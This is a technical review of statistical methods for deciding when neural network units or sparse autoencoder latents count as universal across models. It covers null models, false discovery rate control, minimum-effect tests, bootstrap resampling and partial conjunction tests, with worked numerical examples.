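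*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure within each of eleven tasks to select latents whose activations relate to the model's answers. For one prompt about the language spoken in Turkey, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the top-ranked of the 39 selected latents barely changed that probability, while removing the 23rd-ranked one raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after their main analysis, so it only illustrates their point that controlling selection errors doesn't show what intervening on a latent will do.

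| Study | Method | Family | What each latent was tested against | Declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | Holm, 5% | 24,576 latents | Failed or correct answers | 146 |
| Enkhbayar | Knockoffs, 10% | 512 latents | Positive or negative reviews | 129 |
| Khera | e-BH, 5% | 89 latents | Effect of removing the latent | 6 |

### Universality studies

No universality study appears to have applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to matches between individual units. The closest is by You and colleagues, who computed permutation p-values for the similarity between pairs of whole models and corrected them at q = 0.05, separately for each similarity measure and parameter setting. Their discoveries are pairs of models that resemble each other more than expected by chance, and they don't identify matching features.

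Studies of individual units still use similarity cutoffs. Nandan and colleagues, for example, applied one to excess correlation. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* describes other ways to compare latents, including one-to-one assignment and crosscoders, which avoid matching by training one shared set of latents for several layers. These methods identify corresponding latents, but they don't limit how many of the matches are false.

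The missing test would take little computation for a cutoff that a study has already chosen. The 1,253 neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found above 0.5 would meet a 5% target if no more than about 62 neurons passed the same cutoff in an average shuffle. On 100 million tokens, chance correlations are so small that the number would almost certainly be close to zero. But if the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure chose the cutoff instead, it would probably declare most of the other 97,051 neurons universal as well, because with that much text even a weak pattern shared by two neurons is stronger than anything a shuffle produces.

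## What should a match have to beat, if weak matches already beat pure chance?

The more text a study uses, the weaker a correlation can be and still beat every shuffle. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* shows that, for two unrelated units with bell-shaped activations, the squared correlation over n independent observations follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 2)/2. Its mean is 1/(n − 1), so a chance correlation is typically about 1/√(n − 1) in size. The best of 98,304 unrelated candidates typically reaches about 4.3 times that.

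| Independent observations | One unrelated candidate | Best of 98,304 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.043 |

If a study's 100 million tokens come from 100,000 documents and each document counts as a single observation, the best match expected by chance is about 0.014. For most units, the right figure is probably between 0.0004 and 0.014.

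Suppose a neuron's best match has a correlation of 0.05. Even with only 100,000 independent observations, this is 16 times the typical size of a chance correlation, and the p-value is around 10⁻⁵¹ after accounting for all 98,304 candidates. Yet one unit's activation explains only 0.25% of the variance in the other's. Two units that each correlate 0.22 with whether the text is English, and have nothing else in common, correlate about 0.05 with each other. The lowest cutoff for a match in the studies described so far is 0.4.

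These figures can fail when both the unit and the candidates it is compared with are rare, because a few coincidences can then produce a high correlation. *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection* (2015) derives the distribution of the largest chance correlation for very large numbers of candidates, where simulation would take too long. The result holds whatever the distribution of the unit being matched, provided that the candidates are independent and normally distributed, so the figures still hold for a rare unit compared with dense neurons.

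### The same p-value for 0.04 and 0.53

Zhang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on three models that process video, audio and text together, and ran each model on episodes of the sitcom *Friends* that four people had watched in a brain scanner. From each autoencoder they selected between 184 and 190 latents whose activity followed the measured response of one of seven brain networks. For each pair of models, they matched the selected latents one to one, computed the absolute correlation of each match over 13,383 time points of about 1.5 seconds each, and averaged the results.

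| Pair of models | Average correlation of matched latents | Largest average under any time shift | Average for random sets of other latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni and Ming-flash-omni-2.0 | 0.526 | 0.038 | 0.041 |
| Qwen3-Omni and MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.534 | 0.039 | 0.042 |
| Ming-flash-omni-2.0 and MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.507 | 0.038 | 0.037 |

Repeating the pairing after each time shift never produced an average correlation as high as the real one, so every pair of models got the smallest possible p-value, 1/12,045, or 3/12,045 after a Holm correction for three pairs. An average of 0.04 would have produced the same p-value, because it also exceeds every shifted average. The evidence for a substantial match is the size of the correlations, which are more than 13 times the largest shifted value.

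The random sets show that the shifts are easy to beat. Zhang and colleagues did not select the latents in these sets for following the brain, yet in two of the three pairs of models the sets' average is above the largest shifted value for the selected latents. Shifted values for the random sets themselves might be a little higher, but the random latents might well have received the minimum p-value too.

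Neither comparison accounts for how the latents were selected. Zhang and colleagues chose latents in all three models because they followed the same brain recordings, so the latents had something in common before they were paired. If two latents each have a correlation of a with a brain network's response and are otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other is a². The full encoding models, which use 2,048 numbers per time point, predicted brain responses with average correlations of 0.34 to 0.38. Two latents that each reached 0.38 would correlate with each other at 0.14. To reach 0.53 this way, each would need a correlation of 0.73 with the brain response, so selection probably explains only a small part of the result.

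The p-value also applies to the average correlation over the whole set. An average of 0.53 could mean that every pair is near 0.53, or that half are at 0.90 and half at 0.16.

### What different nulls keep and destroy

Shuffling breaks every link between two networks, so a match that beats it shows only that some link exists. A stricter null keeps some of the links, and a match that beats it must reflect something beyond the links it keeps. The right null for a study depends on the claim being tested.

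| Null | What it keeps | What it destroys | What a match that beats it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled documents | Each network's own activation patterns | Every link between the networks | The two units have something in common |
| Randomly rotated layer | The information in the layer | Its division into neurons | A single neuron carries what they have in common |
| Untrained network | The architecture and the text | Everything the network learned | Training produced the similarity |
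| Control matched on firing rate or preferred token | How often the unit fires, or on which tokens | Its more specific function | The units share more than frequency or a token |

Gurnee and colleagues get the excess correlation by subtracting a baseline measured on the rotated layer. Suppose the other network contains an exact copy of a neuron, in a layer of 4,096 neurons that vary independently and by equal amounts. Each random mixture of that layer then has a correlation of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, with the neuron, and the best of 4,096 mixtures reaches about 0.06. A much higher baseline means that the neuron follows a pattern that many neurons in the layer share. Subtracting the baseline therefore discounts broad patterns such as position or language but has little effect on narrow ones.

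*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* uses a related baseline for latents, the principal components of the activations, which are the directions in which the activations vary most. Computing these doesn't require training an autoencoder, so latents that match no better than principal components offer little evidence that the autoencoder found something special.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a general procedure for using an untrained network as the baseline. The researcher replaces the network's weights with random ones, runs the entire interpretability method on the result, records the score, and repeats this many times. Comparing the real score with the random-network scores gives a p-value, as in a permutation test. In a universality study, each repetition requires training a new autoencoder on the random network, so thousands of repetitions are impractical.

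An untrained network can be a hard baseline to beat. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) fitted linear maps that predict one model's activations from another's. In Pythia language models, a map explained 82% of the variance when the target model was trained and 19% when it was untrained. In ESM-2 protein models, it explained 47% and 39%. Untrained activations are probably predictable because even a random network passes along which token or amino acid it is reading. A universality study of protein models that compared its matches only with shuffled data would attribute similarity to training even though most of it was there before training.

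*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* uses a control that could be mistaken for this one. It takes 128 latents from one autoencoder and gives each the match that belongs to another latent. This shows how often random pairs of trained latents pass the study's test. The paper notes that the control does not isolate any effect of decoder learning, since both autoencoders are trained and only the pairing changes.

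The control matched on preferred tokens rules out a kind of similarity that the other nulls do not. Suppose one token makes up 1% of a text, and units A and B each fire on half of its occurrences, chosen independently, and nowhere else. Their correlation is about 0.50, although they share only a preferred token. If each fires on 60% of the occurrences, the correlation is about 0.60, and the pair would probably pass the 0.5 cutoff for excess correlation, because a random mixture of neurons rarely tracks one token closely.

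A researcher can test for this by shuffling B's activations only among positions that hold the same token. The correlation between A and B stays at about 0.50 under this shuffle, so the real value is not unusual. If both units instead fire on the same half of the token's occurrences, for example only when it opens a sentence, the real correlation is 1 while the shuffled one is still 0.50. Because this shuffle moves individual activations instead of whole documents, its p-values will be somewhat too small.

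### When a control preserves too little

Beating a control is little evidence if the control had no chance of passing the test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives an example from its experiments with autoencoders trained on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. It paired each latent with the next token that was most over-represented when the latent fired. The enrichment is the token's frequency at those positions divided by its frequency in the whole text, and a latent passed the test if its enrichment was above 4.

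The paper reports the same test on four controls for each layer: a random direction, a latent's decoder vector with its entries scrambled, the same vector with noise added, and a latent that almost never fires. All 16 controls failed, with enrichments of 1.2 or less, but the paper concludes that "this suite tests little". The noisy copies should have been the hardest controls, yet their enrichments were 1.0 to 1.2, compared with 137 to 187 for the original latents.

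The noisy copies differed from real latents in when they fired as well as in direction. The noise was 0.6 times as long as the decoder vector, so a copy would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.86 with the original and count as its match at the usual 0.7 cutoff. But a real latent fires only when it is among the 32 strongest on a token, while a copy fired wherever the activations pointed even slightly in its direction. A unit's enrichment can't exceed 1 divided by its firing rate, so a unit that fires on a quarter of all tokens can't pass a threshold of 4. If the copies fired that often, they would have failed regardless of their direction.

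Using varied controls didn't help either. They scored 2.83 out of a possible 3 on the paper's measure of how evenly controls are spread over different types.

The paper also used a harder control. It removed each strongly enriched latent from the model and checked whether this hurt predictions of the latent's preferred token more than other predictions. For each one, it repeated the test with three other latents from the same layer that fired about as often and as strongly but preferred different tokens. Of 405 latents, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of the controls. The controls were real latents that affected the model's predictions, so they could have passed if firing often and strongly were enough. The 45% is less certain, because in Pythia-410M the test often failed to detect directions chosen to affect the token.

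A universality study can check its null in the same way, by comparing the null's best matches with the cutoff. If shuffled data never produce a best match above 0.014, beating them adds almost no evidence for a match of 0.5. Beating the token-preserving shuffle is informative if that shuffle often produces best matches of 0.45.

### Testing against 0.5 instead of zero

Another way to raise the bar is to compute a p-value, as the shuffle does, but test a different hypothesis. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* does this in a physics example, in which a program infers an undetected particle when a measured quantity doesn't balance. A detector that is miscalibrated by a few percent also creates an imbalance, which becomes highly significant with enough data. The program therefore ignores any imbalance below 6% of the input. As a result, it misses a real particle carrying 5%, even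 though that imbalance is 31 standard errors from zero.

In a universality study, the corresponding minimum-effect null is that the true correlation between a unit and its best match is at most 0.5. The true correlation is the value the study would find with unlimited text of the same kind. A small p-value then means that a correlation as high as the observed one would be unlikely if the true correlation were 0.5 or less.

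For bell-shaped activations, the statistician R. A. Fisher's transformation makes this easy to compute:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For n independent observations, z is approximately normally distributed around its true value, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) regardless of the true correlation. A correlation of 0.5 becomes z = 0.549, and 0.53 becomes z = 0.590. With 10,000 observations, the standard error is 0.010, so the difference is about 4.1 standard errors and p is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. With 1,000 observations, the difference is only 1.3 standard errors and p is about 0.10.

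The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure works on these p-values as usual. The next table shows the correlation a neuron needs if the study declares 1,253 of 98,304 neurons universal at a false discovery rate of 5%, which requires p-values of at most 6.4 × 10⁻⁴.

| Independent observations | Partner chosen on other data | Partner chosen on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.508 | 0.513 |
| 10,000 | 0.524 | 0.541 |
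| 1,000 | 0.573 | 0.623 |
| 100 | 0.704 | 0.810 |

The last column multiplies each p-value by 98,304 to cover the worst case, where a unit has many candidates with true correlations close to 0.5 and the best of them looks better than it is. A researcher can avoid this penalty by choosing the partner on half of the documents and testing it on the other half. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) follow the same principle of not running a test on the data used to choose it.

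With plenty of text, the test therefore barely changes the cutoff but gives it an error rate. On average, no more than 5% of the declared matches have a true correlation of 0.5 or less. A false match may still be a real relationship, since a pair with a true correlation of 0.49 counts as false. The test also doesn't justify choosing 0.5 over 0.4.

Storey's estimate of the share of unmatched units stops working with a minimum-effect null, because it assumes that those units' p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Against this null, a unit with a true correlation of 0.2 has a p-value close to 1. If nearly all units are like that, the estimate with λ = 0.5 comes out near 200%.

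### Resampling documents

Real activations are not bell-shaped, and tokens in the same document depend on one another, so Fisher's standard error is usually too small. A bootstrap over documents estimates the uncertainty from the data:

1. Split the documents in half at random, and use one half to find the unit's best match.
2. For each document in the other half, record the number of tokens, the sum of each unit's activations, the sum of each unit's squared activations, and the sum of the products of the two.
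3. Draw as many documents as that half contains, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Add up their totals and compute the correlation.
4. Repeat step 3 B times.
5. Set p = (1 + the number of resampled correlations that are 0.5 or less) / (B + 1).

The resampled correlations vary roughly as much as the correlation would across different sets of documents. After step 2 the researcher doesn't need the activations again, and only pairs with correlations near or above the cutoff need the test.

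The bootstrap is especially useful for units that depend on a few documents. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, 118 of the 600 latents selected for the removal test had the same preferred token, the "send" in "Townsend". All 140 of its occurrences in the text used to choose the tokens came from one article. Suppose two such latents fire only in that article and have a correlation of 1. Treating the 140 tokens as independent would make the evidence look overwhelming. But about 37% of bootstrap samples leave the article out. In those samples neither latent fires, so the pair has no correlation above 0.5, and p can't fall below about 0.37.

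A unit that fires in d documents is missing from about e⁻ᵈ of the samples, so it must fire in at least eight documents of the test half to reach a p-value of 6.4 × 10⁻⁴. For rare units, this requirement replaces an arbitrary minimum firing rate.

The same resampling works when the baseline differs from unit to unit. In each sample, a researcher can recompute a unit's best match and its best match against a rotated layer or a matched control, then test whether the difference exceeds a stated margin.

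### Taking the null from the other units

In 2004, the statistician Bradley Efron proposed estimating the null from the results themselves. He reasoned that most results in a study of thousands of units are uninteresting, so the bulk of the distribution shows what an uninteresting result looks like. The researcher fits a bell curve, which Efron called the empirical null, to the center of the distribution and compares each unit with that curve.

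Suppose the Fisher-transformed best matches of 98,304 neurons form a central hump with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.06, and a long tail to the right. A correlation of 0.42 becomes 0.448 after the transform, which is 3.3 standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal curve fitted to the hump, we would expect about 48 ordinary neurons above that value. If 1,000 neurons are actually above it, the estimated false share is 4.8%, and the study could use 0.42 as its cutoff. This cutoff accounts for the broad patterns the typical neuron shares with the other network, without anyone having to list them first.

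The method depends on the great majority of units being uninteresting, and Efron had in mind about 90% or more. That is plausible for neurons, but Paulo and Belrose found counterparts for 42% of the latents in Pythia 160M, and a hump containing so many real matches would be a poor null. The method also counts a match only if it is exceptional compared with the other units. If every neuron in a network had a counterpart with a correlation of 0.9, the hump would sit at 0.9 and the method would identify no universal neurons.

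### Estimates with intervals instead of tests

A critic could object that all of these tests give a yes-or-no result for something that comes in degrees. Gurnee and colleagues themselves write that notions of universality are usually not binary, and that two components can range from formally identical to sharing only a common motif. On the critic's view, a study should estimate how similar each unit is to its best match, with an interval, instead of declaring units universal.

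Baker and Li's experiments support the objection. They trained each type of autoencoder 13 times with different seeds and compared types with a permutation test of four million shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value was 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. Results varied so little between seeds that two types explaining 82.8% and 84.6% of the variance reached this minimum, and a far larger difference would have given the same p-value. They therefore also report the differences themselves. When another comparison gave p = 0.39, they said they had failed to detect a difference, not that the two types were equivalent. Similarly, a unit's absence from a list of matches doesn't show that it has no match.

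A confidence interval for the correlation works better here than a test against zero. A unit passes if its whole interval is above 0.5, fails if the whole interval is below 0.5, and is left undecided by the text if the interval includes 0.5. With 100,000 independent observations and a correlation near 0.5, an interval strict enough for a list of 1,253 out of 98,304 neurons extends about 0.008 to either side. If neurons are distributed around the cutoff as in Nandan and colleagues' data, only about 0.7% of them would remain undecided.

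But such an interval is equivalent to the minimum-effect test, because a unit passes when its interval excludes 0.5. Anyone who picks units to study also has to choose a cutoff, and picking the highest estimates favours units whose estimates are too high by chance. Benjamini and Yekutieli showed in 2005 that ordinary 95% intervals are too narrow for units selected this way, and that intervals at a level of 1 − Rq/m, for R selected units out of m, correct for the selection. For 1,253 neurons and q = 0.05, that means 99.94% intervals. The objection is therefore strongest against testing for any relationship at all, and against reporting a universal fraction without the underlying distribution. It is weaker against a test with a stated minimum effect when the goal is a list of units.

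Intervals from resampled documents also leave out most of the uncertainty about a universal neuron, which comes from the choice of networks to compare. They only describe how much the correlation between two particular networks would change with different text. Gurnee and colleagues found an average spread of 0.105 across four copies, which is 13 times the 0.008 margin.

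## When does a feature count as universal across more than two networks?

The strength of a neuron's best match varies from one copy of a network to the next, so a study with several copies needs a rule for combining the comparisons. For example, if a neuron has excess correlations of 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.00 with four copies and the cutoff is 0.5, the rule determines whether the neuron counts as universal.

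| Rule | What the neuron needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matched in at least one copy | One value above 0.5 | Passes |
| Matched in at least u of n copies, here three of four | Three values above 0.5 | Passes |
| Matched in all n copies | Four values above 0.5 | Fails |
| Matched on average | A mean above 0.5 | Passes with 0.525 |

All four rules appear in published work, usually under the same word, "universal" or "shared" or "stable".

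### How the errors change with the number of networks

Suppose the comparisons are independent, and in each one a neuron without a counterpart has a 0.1% chance of passing the cutoff, while a neuron with a counterpart in every network has a 90% chance. The table shows how many of 98,304 neurons without counterparts would pass at least one comparison, and what share of neurons with counterparts in every network would pass all of them.

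| Other networks | False matches under "at least one" | Real matches kept under "all" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 90% |
| 4 | 393 | 66% |
| 8 | 784 | 43% |
| 95 | 8,913 | 0.005% |

As networks are added, a rule requiring at least one match lets through more features that matched by luck, while a rule requiring a match in every network misses more real ones. Requiring an intermediate number of matches works much better. With four networks, requiring two matches lets through fewer than one false neuron on average and keeps 99.6% of the real ones.

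In practice, comparisons across runs are not independent. In the nine autoencoders that Paulo and Belrose trained, about 58% of latents had no match when compared with one other run. If every latent had the same independent 58% chance of going unmatched in each run, only 1.3% would still be unmatched after eight runs, but about 35% were. The same latents repeatedly go unmatched, so the "all" rule loses fewer real matches than the table suggests.

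Dependence also weakens the protection against false matches. A neuron that responds to French text will resemble some French neuron in every copy, so a match based on this broad pattern passes all four comparisons as easily as one. Requiring a match to recur guards against luck in a single comparison, but a null that preserves broad patterns is still necessary.

The "all" rule also becomes stricter as a study adds networks, which makes fractions from different studies hard to compare. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* calls a latent persistent if it has a match in every larger autoencoder of a series. In autoencoders with 512, 4,096 and 32,768 latents, 59.2%, 72.6% and 48.5% of the latents were persistent, respectively. A latent in the smallest autoencoder needs the most matches, so the three percentages measure slightly different things. Starting from autoencoders with another seed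 gave nearly the same figures (57.2%, 72.7% and 48.8%).

### What an average can hide

A neuron with an excess correlation of zero in one of four copies still passes the average rule if the other three average at least 0.67. Gurnee and colleagues use this rule, but in GPT2-medium the gap between a neuron's best-matching and worst-matching copies averaged only 0.049 over all neurons and, as already mentioned, 0.105 over the universal ones. That second average means that at most 15% of the universal neurons, or 188 of 1,253, can have a gap of 0.70 or more. The real number is probably far smaller, because reaching 188 would require all the other universal neurons to have no gap. Averaging therefore did little harm in their data, though it could do more in networks that differ in more than their seed.

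Averaging the fractions instead of the correlations also leaves unclear whether the same neurons passed in each comparison. The 5.71% that Nandan and colleagues found late in training is an average over comparisons of one copy with four others. If the same neurons passed each time, 5.71% are universal under every rule. If different neurons passed each time, 22.8% have a match in at least one copy and none has a match in all four.

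The same ambiguity affects high match rates. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained an autoencoder with 15 latents five times on layer 16 of the model ORZ-7B. With one-to-one pairing and a cutoff of 0.7, it reports an average match rate of 93.3% over the ten pairs of runs, or 140 of 150 possible matches. Each run therefore had an average of four failed matches across its four comparisons. For a run with four failures, 14 of its 15 latents recur in every other run if the failures all involved the same latent, but only 11 do if they involved four different latents.

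### The partial conjunction test

The permutation test gives a unit one p-value per network. A test for "at least u of n" has to combine them into one. Benjamini and Heller (2008), in *Screening for Partial Conjunction Hypotheses*, introduced such a test for brain imaging, where a researcher may want to find locations that are active in at least u of n mental tasks. The null hypothesis is that fewer than u of the n effects are real. To test it, the researcher sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest and computes

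p = (n − u + 1) × (the u-th smallest p-value)

Suppose a unit has p-values of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.3 against four networks.

| Claim | Calculation | p-value | Fisher's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched in at least one | 4 × 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.00000015 |
| Matched in at least two | 3 × 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.00007 |
| Matched in at least three | 2 × 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Matched in all four | 1 × 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

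At the 5% level, the data support a match in at least three networks but not in all four. The test for a match in all four uses only the largest p-value, with no multiplier, because a false claim requires the unit to pass the test in a network where it has no counterpart.

The multiplier in the other rows comes from counting the networks without a counterpart. If fewer than u matches are real, at least n − u + 1 of the networks contain no counterpart. If we choose n − u + 1 of these, only u − 1 other networks remain, so whenever u of the p-values are at or below some value x, at least one comes from a chosen network. Each chosen network has a probability of at most x of producing such a p-value, so the probability that any of them does is at most (n − u + 1) × x.

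This argument doesn't assume that the comparisons are independent, but Fisher's method, in the last column of the table, does. Fisher's method drops the u − 1 smallest p-values, multiplies the rest together, and computes how often that many independent p-values would have a product that small. It can give much stronger evidence when several p-values are low.

Universality studies usually violate the assumption, because they compare the same reference unit with every other network on the same text. If the unit fires on a few passages where French neurons are also active, its correlation with French neurons rises in all those networks at once. Genetic studies have a similar problem when they reuse participants. Dey, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Testing of Partial Conjunction Hypotheses for Assessing Replicability Across Dependent Studies*, simulated five studies of 10,000 genetic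 variants and looked for variants with an effect in at least two. Three methods that assume independent studies exceeded their 20% false discovery rate target when the correlation between studies was moderate or large, while the formula above stayed within it.

*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) applies the test to the claim that one algorithm outperforms another on at least u of N datasets.

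### From one unit to thousands

To produce a list of units, researchers choose u in advance, compute one partial conjunction p-value per unit and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to those m values. A false discovery is then a unit that they declare matched in at least u networks but that has counterparts in fewer than u.

Because of the multiplier, declaring 1,253 of 98,304 neurons matched in at least three of four copies takes 3,138 shuffles per comparison, twice the 1,569 needed for a single pair of networks.

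Running the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure on each pair of networks and keeping the units that appear on every list can give a false discovery rate far above the target. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 units have strong matches in copy B, 1,000 have strong matches in copy C, and only 20 have both. At a 5% target, each list contains the 1,000 real matches and about 47 false ones, so a unit without a match in C has about a 0.5% chance of appearing on C's list. About five of the 980 units matched only in B appear on C's list by chance, and about five of those matched only in C appear on B's. The overlap has 20 real entries and about ten false ones, a false discovery rate of about a third. Applying the procedure to the larger of each unit's two p-values, which is the partial conjunction p-value for "both", would return the 20 real entries, with a false one in only about one study in five. The problem is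 smaller when the same units match in most copies, as results from the nine autoencoders suggest they do.

Dependence between units matters here too. Bogomolov (2021), in *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis*, proves that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, applied to partial conjunction p-values, controls the false discovery rate under most of the kinds of dependence she considers. One such case is several independent studies, each with positively dependent tests. Comparisons that share a reference network don't quite fit this case, so a cautious researcher can use the stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli limits instead.

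The test is conservative for units that match nowhere, because a partial conjunction p-value reaches its stated error rate only when exactly u − 1 of the matches are real. With independent comparisons, a neuron with no counterpart in any of four copies gets a p-value of 0.001 or less for "at least three" matches about once in two billion tries, instead of once in a thousand. Dey and colleagues recover some of the lost power by first discarding hypotheses that are very unlikely to pass and then converting the remaining p-values into e-values. In their simulation, this method found nearly 20% more real effects than the standard formula while keeping the false discovery rate on target. A universality study with 100 million tokens would gain less, because its strong matches already have tiny p-values.

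Benjamini, Heller and Yekutieli proposed a procedure that avoids choosing u, and Bogomolov extends it. The researcher selects R of the m units using their "at least one" p-values. For each selected unit, the researcher then tests increasing values of u, starting at 1, at level Rq/m and stops at the first failure. The last u that passed is a lower bound on the number of networks where the unit has a match. If a study selects 9,830 of 98,304 neurons, the level is 0.005 and the unit in the example gets a bound of three. If it selects only 1,253, the level is 0.00064 and the bound is one. The procedure limits the expected share of selected units whose bound is too high.

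None of this makes a weak match more meaningful, so the p-values should still come from a minimum-effect null. For the neuron with excess correlations of 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.00, testing whether each true value exceeds 0.5 would support "at least three of four" but would not reject the null for the last copy.

### Reappearance across 96 autoencoders

A partial conjunction test covers only the networks in the study. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated a reappearance probability for each latent that also applies to new training runs. They calculated it as the share of 95 other autoencoders that had a match at a cutoff of 0.7.

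All 96 were TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents and k = 64, trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 using the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. The runs differed only in their starting weights, so the results don't show how latents vary with the training text or between separately trained copies of GPT-2.

They call a latent stable if its reappearance probability is at least 0.95, which means a match in at least 91 of the 95 runs, and unstable if it is at most 0.05, which means a match in four or fewer. In their comparison of autoencoder types, 52.2% of the latents in this setting were stable and 9.8% were unstable. The universal fraction in this one experiment is therefore about 75% on average across runs, 52% if a latent must match in at least 91 runs, and 90% if it must match in at least five.

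Gerasimov and colleagues describe a distribution with many latents near 1, a smaller group near 0 and relatively few in the middle. The fractions imply that 38% of latents are in neither class, and these must average roughly 0.6 for the overall average to be 0.75. Many latents therefore match in some runs and not in others, even if their scores are spread thinly over a wide range. A second table, from a sweep over layers and autoencoder sizes, gives 44.7% stable and 8.0% unstable for GPT-2 layer 7 at the same size, so the fractions are uncertain by several percentage points. The sweep used 21 autoencoders per layer, which may explain part of the difference.

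The cutoff matters more than one-to-one pairing, which changed almost none of these matches. In Appendix B.2 of the paper, the researchers varied the 0.7 cutoff for several types of autoencoder. As it rose, the stable fraction fell and the unstable fraction grew for every type. At every cutoff tested, autoencoders with a ReLU activation and a penalty on total activation were the most stable, JumpReLU autoencoders came next, and TopK and BatchTopK were nearly identical. However, the researchers caution that the size and membership of the stable and unstable classes depend on the cutoff.

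The choice of cutoff can determine whether a latent counts as stable. Suppose a latent's best-match similarity averages 0.75 across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.03. At a cutoff of 0.7 it reappears in about 95% of runs and counts as stable, but at 0.8 it reappears in about 5% and counts as unstable. A reappearance probability near 0 or 1 means that the similarity falls on the same side of the cutoff in nearly every run, so finding latents at both extremes doesn't show that there are two distinct kinds.

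The fractions also depend on how the researcher trains the autoencoder. Keeping 32 latents per token instead of 80 cut the unstable fraction from 11.8% to 5.3%. A ReLU autoencoder with similar sparsity to the main setting had 0.3% unstable latents, but it explained 83.3% of the variance, compared with 89.2% for the main setting. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. On Pythia-160M, quadrupling the number of latents raised the unstable fraction in layer 7 from 6.2% to 46.8%.

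As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Over a wide range of cutoffs, a much smaller fraction of latents was stable, and most were unstable. Automatically generated explanations of these latents could still score highly, so a latent with a plausible explanation has to be checked for reappearance too.

Unstable latents can still be part of a reproducible subspace. Their decoder vectors occupy fewer dimensions than those of the stable latents, and the main directions they span closely match from run to run. In a synthetic test, the researchers planted 80 features in general directions and 20 in a shared two-dimensional plane. Latents for the 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter, because each run divided the plane differently. Comparing individual units under any of the four rules would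 not show that the runs had found the same plane.

### What four matches out of four prove

Most studies have far fewer than 96 runs. If a latent's true reappearance probability is p and the runs are independent, the chance of a match in all n runs is pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on p is then the value for which pⁿ is 0.05. For four runs this is the fourth root of 0.05, or about 0.47, so a latent that reappears in all four may reappear in fewer than half of all runs.

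| Matches | Lower bound on the reappearance probability |
|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 0.22 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.47 |
| 8 of 8 | 0.69 |
| 20 of 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 of 59 | 0.95 |
| 95 of 95 | 0.97 |

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* labels a latent stable after two matches out of two. At 95% confidence, that result alone is consistent with a reappearance probability as low as 0.22. It takes 59 matches without a failure to show that a single latent reappears at least 95% of the time.

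These bounds treat each latent in isolation, but the other latents add information. Suppose that 52% of latents reappear with probability 0.98, 38% with probability 0.6 and the rest never, roughly as in the GPT-2 results. Then about 53% of latents would match in all four of four runs, and 91% of those would belong to the 0.98 group, although a researcher could not tell which ones made up the other 9%. In a larger autoencoder with many latents at 0.6 and few at 0.98, most of the latents that matched in all four runs could come from the 0.6 group, and four runs would give only a rough idea of which situation applies.

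## How do reported universal fractions change after correction for chance and for the number of tests?

Nobody knows how many latents are truly shared in real networks, so the easiest way to see how a correction changes a universal fraction is to invent a pair of autoencoders with a known number of shared latents.

### An invented pair of autoencoders

Suppose two autoencoders have 20,000 latents each, and 6,000 (30%) of the first one's latents have a real counterpart in the second. Some of the other 14,000 still reach a high best-match similarity, by chance or because many latents follow the same broad patterns.

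| Cutoff | Shared latents that pass | Unshared latents that pass | Real matches | False matches | Reported fraction | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 10% | 5,880 | 1,400 | 36.4% | 19.2% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 1% | 5,100 | 140 | 26.2% | 2.7% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 0.01% | 2,400 | 1.4 | 12.0% | 0.06% |

At a cutoff of 0.5 the reported fraction is too high, because the 1,400 false matches outnumber the 120 real ones that the study misses. At 0.7 it is too low, because the study misses 900 real matches and declares only 140 false ones. At 0.9 almost every declared match is real, but the reported fraction is less than half the true fraction.

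The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would set the cutoff using its own estimate of the share of passing latents that are false matches. It gets this estimate by applying the pass rate for unshared latents to all 20,000. The estimate is 27.5% (2,000/7,280) at a cutoff of 0.5 and 3.8% (200/5,240) at 0.7, so a 5% target puts the cutoff between 0.5 and 0.7.

To find where, we need to know how the pass rates change between the cutoffs in the table. Suppose the rate falls exponentially for unshared latents and linearly for shared ones.

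| Target false discovery rate | Resulting cutoff | Reported fraction | Actual false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.77 | 21.1% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 0.67 | 27.0% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 0.54 | 33.4% | 14% |

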